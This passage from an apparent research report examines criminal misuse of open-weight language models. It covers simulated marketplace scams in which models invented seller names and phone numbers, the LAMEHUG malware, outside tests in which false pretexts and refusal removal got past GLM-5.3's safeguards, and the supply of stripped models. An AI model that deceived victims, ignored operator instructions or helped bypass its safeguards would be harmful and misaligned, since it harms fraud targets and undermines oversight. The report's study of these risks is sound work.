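They also never told the seller that the item didn't exist. An honest person who was giving away old furniture and needed petrol money could have written most of them. Squire's test therefore measures whether a model will hold a conversation that a scammer needs, which is less serious than being willing to steal. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet concluded in its private reasoning that the arrangement was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver". The model had no way to deliver furniture, but this reasoning isn't a plan to defraud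 anyone.

Squire found signs in 472 conversations that the seller had recognised a possible scam, and in 133 of those the buyer still paid. When wary buyers asked for evidence of who the seller was, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM often invented a name or phone number, which has no honest purpose. Wariness still worked fairly well. Where the seller went along with the scam, wary buyers paid in 21% of conversations, compared with 87% to 92% for the other three characters.

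Refusal rates would have missed much of what protected the buyers. Claude Opus refused or warned in only seven conversations, but in 88 it agreed that the buyer should pay on delivery, which defeats the scam. Squire recommends scoring fraud tests by what happens to the other party's money.

The 1,200 conversations cost $18.12 in total, or about 2.5 cents per payment. For four of the open-weight models, the cost per payment was under half a cent, compared with a fee of $35 or $70. Insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia had told Gressel and colleagues that forced labour was cheaper than AI. At these prices, that is probably no longer true, at least for short text conversations.

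The payment rate does not predict how often real buyers would pay. Squire wrote the buyers to be persuadable, and their instructions mentioned a simulation. Each model played both buyer and seller, so a high rate may reflect a gullible buyer as much as a skilful seller. A working scam also needs a marketplace account that survives moderation and a way to move the money.

### Agents that carry out several steps

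Squire's sellers could only talk, but an agent can also carry out parts of a crime, because it is a model connected to tools such as a web browser or an email account. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 44 harmful tasks, each worded four ways, using simulated tools. It scored agents from 0 to 100 on how much of a task they completed correctly.

The open-weight model Qwen3-Next scored 35.1 when the researchers made each request in a single message, and 72.7 when they spread the task over a conversation and tried up to ten approaches. The number of attempts doesn't fully explain the increase. With up to five approaches each, the new conversational method scored 67.8, while an older one designed for chatbots scored only 27.0. Most tests send only one message, so they can seriously understate what an agent will do for a persistent user.

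Switching to languages with less training data did not consistently make the agents more compliant, although studies of chatbots have often found that it does. The main limitation is that the tools were simulated, so an agent that completed every step might still fail against a real bank's fraud checks or a real website's login page.

### What offenders discuss on forums

Laboratory tests can show that a model will help with a crime, but not that criminals want the help. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, looked for evidence of that demand in a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They selected 97,895 discussion threads that contained AI-related terms and began between November 2022 and December 2025, and analysed 3,203 of them closely. They later extended the sample to July 2026, bringing it to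 175,290 threads.

They found modest adoption, mostly in activities that criminals had already automated, such as running fake social media accounts and some kinds of romance scam, manipulating search results, and writing the opening messages of a fraud. Skilled programmers used AI for the same routine coding as programmers elsewhere. Beginners got little from it, because ready-made criminal tools were already available and easier to use. Beginners also valued the company and standing that a forum offers, which learning from a chatbot can't provide.

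Sellers on the forums advertised chatbots with their safeguards supposedly removed, and many users asked for free access. But Hughes and colleagues found very little discussion of whether these products were useful. Most people who adopted AI chose mainstream products, and the researchers saw encouraging signs that the safeguards on those products were limiting harm. This is evidence that criminals as a group have not moved to models without safeguards.

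The study could easily miss private use, though, because forums only show what people are willing to discuss, and a group with a stripped model on its own server has no reason to announce it. The study also left out organised crime groups and governments, which are more likely to have the staff and equipment to run large models. Hughes and colleagues cite research from Anglia Ruskin University which found that communities trading child sexual abuse material do retrain models to suit their purposes and to get around restrictions.

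The forum researchers themselves used an open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to sort the threads. They ran it on their own machines so that sensitive data never left their control. The model was reasonably good at finding relevant threads but almost useless at categorizing them correctly.

### Malicious software that used an open-weight model

Apart from influence campaigns, the best-documented criminal use of an identified open-weight model is in a program called LAMEHUG. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found it in July 2025 in phishing emails to government officials. The Hacker News (2025) reported that CERT-UA identified the model it uses as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba designed for programming. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, lists it as the first known malware to build a language model into its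 operation.

Malicious programs normally contain the commands they will run. LAMEHUG instead contained written descriptions of what the attackers wanted, which it sent to the model. The model returned commands for gathering information about the infected computer and stealing data. Infosecurity Magazine's *New "LameHug" Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* quotes IBM researchers who thought the technique could let attackers change tactics without sending new software, and could make the program harder to detect.

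Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that CERT-UA linked the emails, with only moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. It is unclear whether the operation obtained anything of value. An analysis relayed in OffSeq's *Analyzing LAMEHUG* describes it as apparently a proof of concept, so the attackers may have been testing the idea more than relying on it. Since the descriptions were fixed in advance, a competent programmer could have written the commands directly.

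Qwen's open weights mattered less in this case than one might expect. The program reached the model over the internet through a service at Hugging Face, so a company could in principle have noticed the requests and cut them off. CERT-UA named the standard version of the model, not one with its refusal training removed. System administrators ask for similar commands every day, so very little in the requests would have triggered a refusal. The CopyCop influence network, which ran altered models on its own equipment, is a much clearer example of what downloadable weights make possible.

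By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI gave operational help in terrorism or other mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. These totals don't separate open-weight models from closed ones, and a link to a death doesn't establish that the attack would have failed without the AI.

### Whether AI changes what terrorists can do

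In the May 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin of Coventry University argue that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they do. Glazzard and his colleagues assess a technology by what it can do for a terrorist, how easily the terrorist can get and use it, and its real-world effect.

They accept that language models speed up propaganda and research on targets, and that anyone can get one. But terrorists could already study a target from a laptop, and new kinds of weapon require skill and practical work that a chatbot cannot supply. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s and has yet to show a serious capability. More propaganda doesn't reliably produce more recruits, because people resist persuasion and have limited attention. Religious movements may also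 lose authority if followers learn that a machine wrote their texts.

History also supports their case, since terrorists have tended to adopt new means of communication early but to attack with things that are cheap, reliable and easy to get. The Provisional IRA, for instance, controlled many of its bombs with a timer made to remind motorists about parking meters. In 2009 President Obama warned of terrorist attacks by computer, yet nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Glazzard and colleagues think such warnings divert money and attention from likelier attacks to imagined ones.

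Several other specialists take a similar view. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts a "cumulative rather than revolutionary" effect. Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, find that AI only moderately worsens the more likely scenarios, but that small gains in efficiency can compound into large effects over time. Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI 'purely theoretical'* reports that in 2025 Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism law for the British government, considered the threat "purely theoretical" without further evidence of use. The incidents that Tech Against Terrorism has since collected make that description hard to defend, even if many turn out to be minor.

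Hadley replied in July that he agreed with nearly all of the Coventry group's reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. If terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, a stripped model on private hardware suits them very well. It requires no account and leaves no company with records to hand over. He also distinguishes organisations from individuals who radicalise themselves. An individual may not need secret instructions, but could benefit from a patient partner that corrects mistakes, settles doubts and takes the plan seriously. Prosecutions reveal such cases only months or years later.

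Hadley is more convincing on secrecy. Glazzard and colleagues themselves suggest that fear of surveillance may explain why terrorists have used AI so little, and a private copy removes that fear. Hadley's point about individuals also fits a case they discuss, that of Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021. Chail had talked over his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend. A small model could provide that kind of company because it does not depend on technical knowledge.

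He is less convincing when he describes a stripped frontier model as cheap and simple. He concedes elsewhere in the article that a person could not run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on hardware kept at home, though someone could host it as a service from a country with lax rules. Small stripped models are cheap, but they contain less knowledge. Easier access also doesn't refute the objection that, for weapons, the skill and practical work required hold terrorists back more than a shortage of text.

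Whether a model transforms a crime or only makes it more efficient matters much less for fraud than for terrorism. A terrorist group with a handful of members can't carry out many more attacks just because planning takes less time, but a scammer who can hold a thousand conversations for what one used to cost can reach far more victims with the same trick. Hughes and colleagues expect something similar for cybercrime in general, with existing criminal businesses growing in scale but not suddenly changing their methods.

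## Developers' safety claims compared with outside tests

Investigators rarely learn which model an offender used, so testing the models is a better check on developers' safety claims than recorded crimes are. Outsiders have tested three prominent open-weight models released in 2026: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot's Kimi K3. In 2025 OpenAI took the unusual step of altering its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to find out how dangerous other people could make it.

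Some of these tests used a hosted copy, some a downloaded one and some an altered one, so their results are not directly comparable.

### GLM-5.2 and openly malicious requests

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. About three weeks later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, finished evaluating it. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) lists CAISI's results beside those Z.ai had published. Z.ai had advertised the model's coding skill but had published no results on safeguards or hacking ability.

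CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. It added no filters and left the refusal training intact, so it tested roughly what a private user would get. It also reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

In one test, CAISI used 30 requests for help with attacks on computer systems, including planning them, writing harmful code and evading security software. Many hacking tasks also have legitimate uses, so CAISI gave each request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on each model and kept the one that worked best, but GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests. The jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed, an effect Souly and colleagues had seen in other models.

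CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark developed at Carnegie Mellon University. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. In each task, the model has to build the most powerful exploit it can from a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code on web pages. It works as an agent, with up to 300 turns per task. CAISI recorded how far the model got before refusing to continue, and it never refused.

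Ten tasks is a small sample. A model that independently refused each task with a probability of 26% would still have about a 5% chance of refusing none of the ten. GLM-5.2 might therefore refuse as many as a quarter of such tasks in general, although it had hundreds of opportunities to stop in each one. Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain why it refused most of the 30 requests but none of the ten tasks. CAISI attributes the difference to safeguards that do not fully prevent help with attacks unless the request is overtly malicious.

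SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. The apparent conflict with CAISI's 30 requests probably comes from the wording, since tasks that measure ability seldom include a criminal motive. AISI also saw few refusals when it tested GLM-5.2's hacking skills in July.

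People who defend computer systems also routinely build exploits, so a model that never refuses to build them is not necessarily faulty. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help. A model that had refused all ten of CAISI's tasks might also have been useless to Hugging Face.

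In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI tested the models as people would normally encounter them, with developers' filters on for the American models and none for GLM-5.2, so the difference cannot be attributed to refusal training alone. CAISI scored the answers for compliance and detail but did not check their accuracy, so some of the detailed answers may have been wrong.

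CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on the potential for misuse because its testers changed only the wording of requests and did not alter the weights.

### The layers that came with GLM-5.3

Z.ai made much more specific promises about its next model, GLM-5.3. On August 14, 2026, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions, through a "trusted access" programme.

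Z.ai also delayed the release of the weights by about two weeks to complete its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

Only the refusal training came with the download, because the other protections need an operator between the user and the model. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.ai's guardrails as temporary and contrasts them with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws.

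Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, on the download page, gives scores on 16 capability benchmarks, three of them for hacking, and instructions for running the model locally. Z.ai writes there that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during training. The card has no refusal rates, no mention of request screening or monitoring, and no results from the two weeks of security assessments, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the delay changed the model.

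The two-week delay before the weights came out may have been useful even if it left the model unchanged. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access and launched a programme to check open-source software for flaws. Attackers who download the model cannot exploit flaws that defenders have already repaired. This protection depends on defenders acting quickly, and it applies only to hacking, because a two-week head start gives nobody a comparable way to prepare for fraudulent emails.

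### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

On September 29 Anthropic published its own tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards".

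In *Open weights, no brakes*, a critical commentary on these tests, Vonk (2026) breaks the range down by technique. Anthropic tried each technique 50 times. Giving the model a false reason for the request worked in 64% of attempts. A technique that requires control over the running model worked in 92%, and removing the refusal training worked every time.

GLM-5.3 and Claude can be compared directly only on the test in which the testers gave a false reason for their request. Anyone can lie to a closed service, and Claude refused when the testers did so. Anthropic doesn't let customers alter Claude's weights or take control of the running model. The 92% and 100% figures therefore measure the protection Z.ai gave up by publishing the weights, and are weak evidence of how well it had trained the model. The 64% figure reflects the training, though with 50 attempts the true rate could be anywhere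 from about 50% to 76%. Claude's refusals may also be partly due to filters that a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 lacks.

Z.ai had said it designed its safeguards to distinguish harmful activity from legitimate work, including authorised security testing. Allowing authorised testing makes it more likely that users can get harmful help by falsely claiming to be authorised, because a model can't reliably verify that claim from the text of a conversation. Z.ai had a programme for verifying users, but it verified them through its own service, so it couldn't check the claims of people running a downloaded copy.

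Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before Anthropic altered it, and between 2% and 12% afterwards. The alteration used about $4,400 worth of computing, and the model's scores on science questions did not fall. Anthropic's phrase "without meaningful safeguards" is too strong as a description of the unaltered model. It is reasonable for an attacker with that much money and some skill, but much less so for someone who types a harmful request and gives up when the model refuses.

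Reflection AI's refusal rates for the same model were lower, perhaps partly because many of its test conversations included attempts to get around the refusals.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so its argument that safety depends on keeping the weights private also favors its own products. Vonk points out that the publication ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, a request that may be sincere and also convenient for Anthropic. However, anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests on GLM-5.3, which provides some protection against a biased result. Outsiders can't verify the results for Claude in the same way, because Anthropic controls the service and can change it.

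The tests also took place in a simulation, so a model that agreed to attack something did no damage. As of October 6, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to the researcher Nathan Lambert, cited in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026).

CAISI published a separate assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on September 17. It called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but placed it about four months behind the best American models. Anthropic, in contrast, found it nearly level with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56.

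These findings differ less than they seem to. Mythos Preview dates from April 2026 and GLM-5.3 from August, so saying that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview is much the same as saying it is four months behind. The two organisations also scored results differently. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

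Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, British and US government testers published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested a hosted copy, and the way it was hosted limited them to a small selection of tests.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out simulated attacks. In one exercise, testers gave the model a foothold in a simulated company network and asked it to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed models had completed it in six or seven of ten, but with their system-level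 safeguards switched off.

The simulated network had no active defenders, a route deliberately left open for the attacker, and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The most serious result on ExploitBench is the ability to run any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best models did in about 20 of 41 tasks.

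The assessment doesn't describe what filters, if any, the hosted copy had. The finding is still relevant to the downloadable model, because the refusal training and any filters the host added did not prevent the work. Someone who downloads the model gets only the refusal training, which can hardly be more restrictive on its own. A good result for a hosted copy would not apply to the download in the same way, since it might be due mostly to the filters.

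Reflection AI and Squire tested Kimi K3 with requests related to fraud after its weights were public. Like GLM-5.2, the model was much more likely to refuse when the request made the harm obvious. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has no rule against misuse, so the results do not contradict it.

### Published capability scores hold up better

Developers' figures for hacking ability have been fairly accurate. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 includes ExploitBench scores for three of the models discussed here, and government testers have measured all three themselves.

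| Model | Score published by Z.ai | Score measured by government testers |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 21.4% in one assessment, 24% in another |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 61.1% |

Z.ai had no obvious reason to favor Kimi K3, a competitor's model, and it reported a lower figure for GLM-5.3 than CAISI did. Z.ai also wrote that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores on exploitation benchmarks. Japan's AI Safety Institute reached a similar conclusion in October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

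The agreement is possible because the benchmark is public and Z.ai published its score. The company published no figure for how often GLM-5.3 rejects malicious tasks, so Anthropic's 64% could not be used to confirm or refute what it had said. Developers also have a commercial reason to publish capability scores, which attract programmers, but less reason to publish refusal rates, which attract few customers and give critics something to attack.

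Some outside tests measure behaviour that neither kind of score covers. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has so far recorded for an openly available model. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. Businesses that host a model often rely on written instructions to limit what it does for customers, so this weakness could undermine one of the few cheap safeguards they can add.

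### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

CAISI tested how much help a user could get from a model without changing it. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the most help a capable attacker could get by changing the model. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web, and for hacking, they trained it on practice challenges.

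OpenAI then compared the altered versions with other models. The altered gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" capability level in its own risk policy for both subjects, so the altered gpt-oss should be below it too. OpenAI also compared the altered gpt-oss with other open-weight models, and found that it might slightly increase the biological capability available but did not substantially advance the field. These results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

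OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is a much better way to assess an open-weight release than measuring the intact model's refusal rate, because it assumes that someone will remove the safeguards. OpenAI's estimate is also specific enough to be disproved, which would happen if an outside team trained gpt-oss to outperform o3 at hacking.

The argument depends on OpenAI's own judgement of where the "High" level lies and whether o3 is below it. The worst-case estimate also depends on the quality of the attempt to produce it. OpenAI's researchers have more skill and computing power than nearly any criminal group, so the attempt was strong by the standards of 2025. But the weights will remain available for years, and attackers may find better training methods or connect the model to better tools.

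The comparison with o3 is also of little use outside the two subjects OpenAI chose. It makes sense where only a very capable model would be dangerous, as may be true of biological weapons. But a version of gpt-oss with its refusals removed could help a fraudster while remaining well below any threshold for catastrophe.

Hadley has stated that no developer of a major open-weight model has published a test of removing that model's safeguards. OpenAI's study is a partial exception, since it tested deliberately altered versions of gpt-oss and was published on the day of the model's release. But it tested how capable an altered gpt-oss could become in biology and hacking, and Hadley also wants developers to test how their models respond to the whole range of terrorist requests once the safeguards are gone. Much of that range, such as choosing a target or hiding a plan, falls outside those two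 fields.

The study and the refusal results in the model card together provide OpenAI's own figures for gpt-oss before and after alteration. Reflection AI's tests are an outside check on the unaltered version.

### Kinds of gap between claims and results

The table lists each developer's position beside the copy tested and the main result. OpenAI did its own testing, and outsiders did the rest.

| Model | Developer's position on safeguards | Copy tested | Main result |
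|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | No safeguard results published | Downloaded and unaltered (CAISI) | Refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, and none of 10 exploit tasks |
| GLM-5.3 | Screening, monitoring, refusal training and a two-week delay | Intact and altered (Anthropic) | Testers bypassed the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts |
| Kimi K3 | No rule on misuse in the licence | Hosted, before the weights came out (UK AISI and CAISI) | Safeguards did not stop exploit development |
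| gpt-oss | Refusal results and a worst-case study published | Altered (OpenAI) | Weaker than o3 in biology and hacking |

Z.ai said it trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks but did not publish a measure of how well the training worked. Wan and colleagues found that such omissions are common. A missing result doesn't mean that a safeguard is poor. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted public jailbreaks moderately well. None of the publicly known attacks that hijack an agent through hidden instructions succeeded against it either. Z.ai could have advertised both results. Without published tests, buyers cannot tell whether a developer did the safety work it claims.

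A developer can describe its service accurately and still mislead people who download the model, because the service and the download have the same name. Z.ai's screening and monitoring may work very well for its own customers, but Anthropic could call the released model unprotected without contradicting Z.ai's description, since the two companies were talking about different copies. Readers can usually resolve this by checking who would have to operate each promised protection, because any protection the developer operates isn't in the download.

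GLM-5.3's refusals depend on how a request is worded. It refuses more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, but a false explanation gets past it in 64% of attempts, so a developer could truthfully cite the first figure and a critic the second. Better training might narrow this gap, but can't close it without making the model refuse honest people who make the same requests. The gap is probably wider for fraud than for hacking, because a fraudster often doesn't need a false explanation.

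CAISI, the UK's AISI and Anthropic tested these models for hacking and sometimes biology, and OpenAI's worst-case study covered both. Misuse in these two areas could cause the largest disasters, and hacking is also easy to test because an exploit either works or doesn't. The tests did not cover fraud or impersonation, which developers' use policies commonly prohibit.

A model's score for building browser exploits does not indicate whether it will write deceptive messages for fraud, although hacking and fraud overlap. When GLM-5.2 came out, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) warned that it was becoming easier for criminals to automate and personalise their attacks, and a personalised attack often begins with a deceptive message. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the available evidence on fraud comes mainly from Reflection AI, which releases a competing model,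 and from Squire's simulated delivery scam.

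## What happens to safeguards after release

Developers usually test the version of a model they release, but users can remove refusal training from downloaded weights and share the altered copy. Users can also weaken refusal training by accident. A shop that fine-tunes a model on harmless customer-service records may make it refuse fewer harmful requests, and may offer it to the public without noticing the change.

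In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how much fine-tuning weakened the safeguards of a small version of Meta's Llama 3, using StrongREJECT's harm score from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.35 on average after fine-tuning on harmless material, compared with 0.85 after deliberate attempts to make it harmful. The researchers searched for the training settings that raised the score most, so a business that chose settings for its own purposes would probably weaken the safeguards less.

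### The safety gap

The safety gap is the harmful help a model gives without its safeguards minus the harmful help it gives with them. The invented model in the earlier explanation of harm scores answered 40 of 100 harmful requests with an average usefulness of 0.5, for a score of 0.20. Suppose someone removes its refusal training, and it now answers 95 of the same requests equally well:

harm score without safeguards = (5 × 0 + 95 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.475

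safety gap = 0.475 − 0.20 = 0.275

The gap depends on the model's ability as well as how often it refuses. If a more capable model also went from 40 answers to 95, but its answers averaged 0.8 for usefulness, its score would rise from 0.32 to 0.76, a gap of 0.44.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap in ten models from two older families, Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). The team ran two tests and multiplied the results, because a direct test would have needed real questions about weapons with expert answers, which would be dangerous to publish. One test measured how often a model complied with requests for help with biological, chemical or computer attacks, and the other measured how many harmless multiple-choice questions on related science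 and computing it answered correctly.

The intact Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of biology requests, while those with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards barely changed the models' knowledge. The smallest Llama model answered about 55% of the biology questions correctly and the largest about 85%. If both complied with 95% of requests once their safeguards were removed, multiplying compliance by accuracy would give combined scores of about 0.52 and 0.81.

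The safety gap grew with model size in both families. Most of the intact Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so someone who tested only those would have missed the trend.

The absolute scores are less reliable than the trend. A model that guessed at random would get about a quarter of the four-option questions right, so it would score about 0.24 if it complied with 95% of requests. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may do worse on a real weapons question than on a harmless exam question. The gap may grow more slowly for fraud than for weapons, because even a fairly small model can write a convincing email.

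### Why a willing model may not be a competent one

Hossain and colleagues raised the harm score of all 21 open-weight models in their main experiment above 0.74 while lowering each model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They set that limit because some alterations reduce a model's general abilities far more. When they maximised the harm score without the limit, one Qwen model's accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. Its harm score suggested it was very dangerous, but it had probably lost much of the ability that would make it useful to a criminal.

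Refusals and general skills depend on the same weights, so an alteration that suppresses refusals may also impair the model's ability to recall facts or follow instructions. In the Safety Gap Toolkit experiments, one way of removing safeguards typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with less damage in larger models. Another had almost no effect. Anthropic's alteration of GLM-5.3 didn't lower the model's scores on science questions either, so a skilled person can often avoid the damage.

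In the worked example, suppose that removing the refusals also cut the average usefulness of the answers from 0.5 to 0.2. The model would then answer 95 requests instead of 40, but its harm score would be 0.19, slightly lower than before.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 altered models from Hugging Face on 50 unsafe requests. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for five unaltered models. The true refusal rate of the altered models may be below 20%, because the study counted nonsense and technical errors as failures to comply. Size made little difference to how often the models complied, and some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. This is consistent with the toolkit's results, in which larger models posed a greater risk mainly because they had more knowledge.

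Removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it anything it failed to learn in training, so it may give a confident wrong answer where it once declined. A fraudster can judge a draft email by reading it, but someone who asks for instructions for a weapon may have no safe way to check them. The model's errors therefore probably protect the public better against weapons than against fraud.

### From the uploader to the user

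Most people who use a model with its refusals removed did not modify it themselves. Someone else removes the refusals and uploads the result to a repository, a page on a site such as Hugging Face that stores a model's files. Others may repackage it, and users either download a copy or use one through a hosting company or an application.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), traced the supply chain for models stripped of their safeguards from January 2024 to early March 2026. It found at least 1,055 accounts that had published such models, 61% of them only once. Output rose from about 89 new models a month to about 338 after a tool released in late 2025 automated much of the work. The head of another AI security company told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 is now enough to strip a model (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*).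 That can only be true of small models, since Anthropic used about $4,400 worth of computing to alter GLM-5.3.

The original developer's rules often don't forbid removing a model's safety measures. Llama was the most common starting point in Sokhansanj's data, with 4,386 altered versions. Meta's policies for Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't ban such removal, so many of the people who uploaded these versions probably didn't violate Meta's terms.

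A model stripped of its safeguards may still be too large to run on an ordinary computer. Volunteers compress such models and upload the smaller versions, sometimes at users' request. 10a Labs counted 8,164 compressed copies of 3,471 originals. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs reports that copies of them survive elsewhere.

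People have also organised to save altered models from deletion. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users of another site, Civitai, learned that it was about to ban image models of real people, then downloaded the models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face. The same could easily happen with text models, because a repository cannot control copies that people have already downloaded.

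Hosting companies seem to have played a smaller part. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one stripped model among the 529 available through the OpenRouter service. But 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a stripped model from an established uploader and sells access to it. Customers of such a company don't need a powerful computer, but they can't be as certain of privacy as someone running a copy at home. Volunteers also published 73 repackaged versions of the commissioned model, adding to the supply of downloadable models.

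Some people use stripped models through applications, without running the models themselves. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that used or recommended stripped models. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and security tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. At least 110 mentioned a connection to the messaging service Telegram, where a user can talk to a model without knowing how to install one.

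The company classified a quarter of these applications as explicitly malicious. That figure is uncertain because one AI model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement. The category was also broad, covering hacking, fraud and content that exploited the lack of safeguards. A published application may also have few or no users.

Users of models stripped of their safeguards can become victims themselves. In *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, Faisal (2026) reports that a November 2026 scan of nearly 3.3 million public repositories found five containing a hidden program that let an attacker control the user's computer. Two of the five were advertised as "uncensored". People had downloaded the five 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them. This is a very small share of the repositories scanned, but someone looking for a stripped model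 usually has to trust an anonymous uploader.

### How many stripped models there are

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could ...* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with their safeguards removed. Other counts differ widely, mostly because they measure different things.

| Count by | Period or date | What it includes | Number |
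|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Text models with labels such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original stripped models only | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals, compressed copies, combined models and training datasets | 12,360 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models altered by one particular method | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels for missing safeguards | Over 6,500 |

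The first four counts each have a weakness. Sokhansanj's count probably includes some role-playing models that still refuse harmful requests. A count limited to one method misses models altered in other ways. 10a Labs relied on an AI classifier that nobody had checked. But the supply has clearly grown, as NPR reports that in 2024 Hugging Face had only about 600 models of the kind NPR counted.

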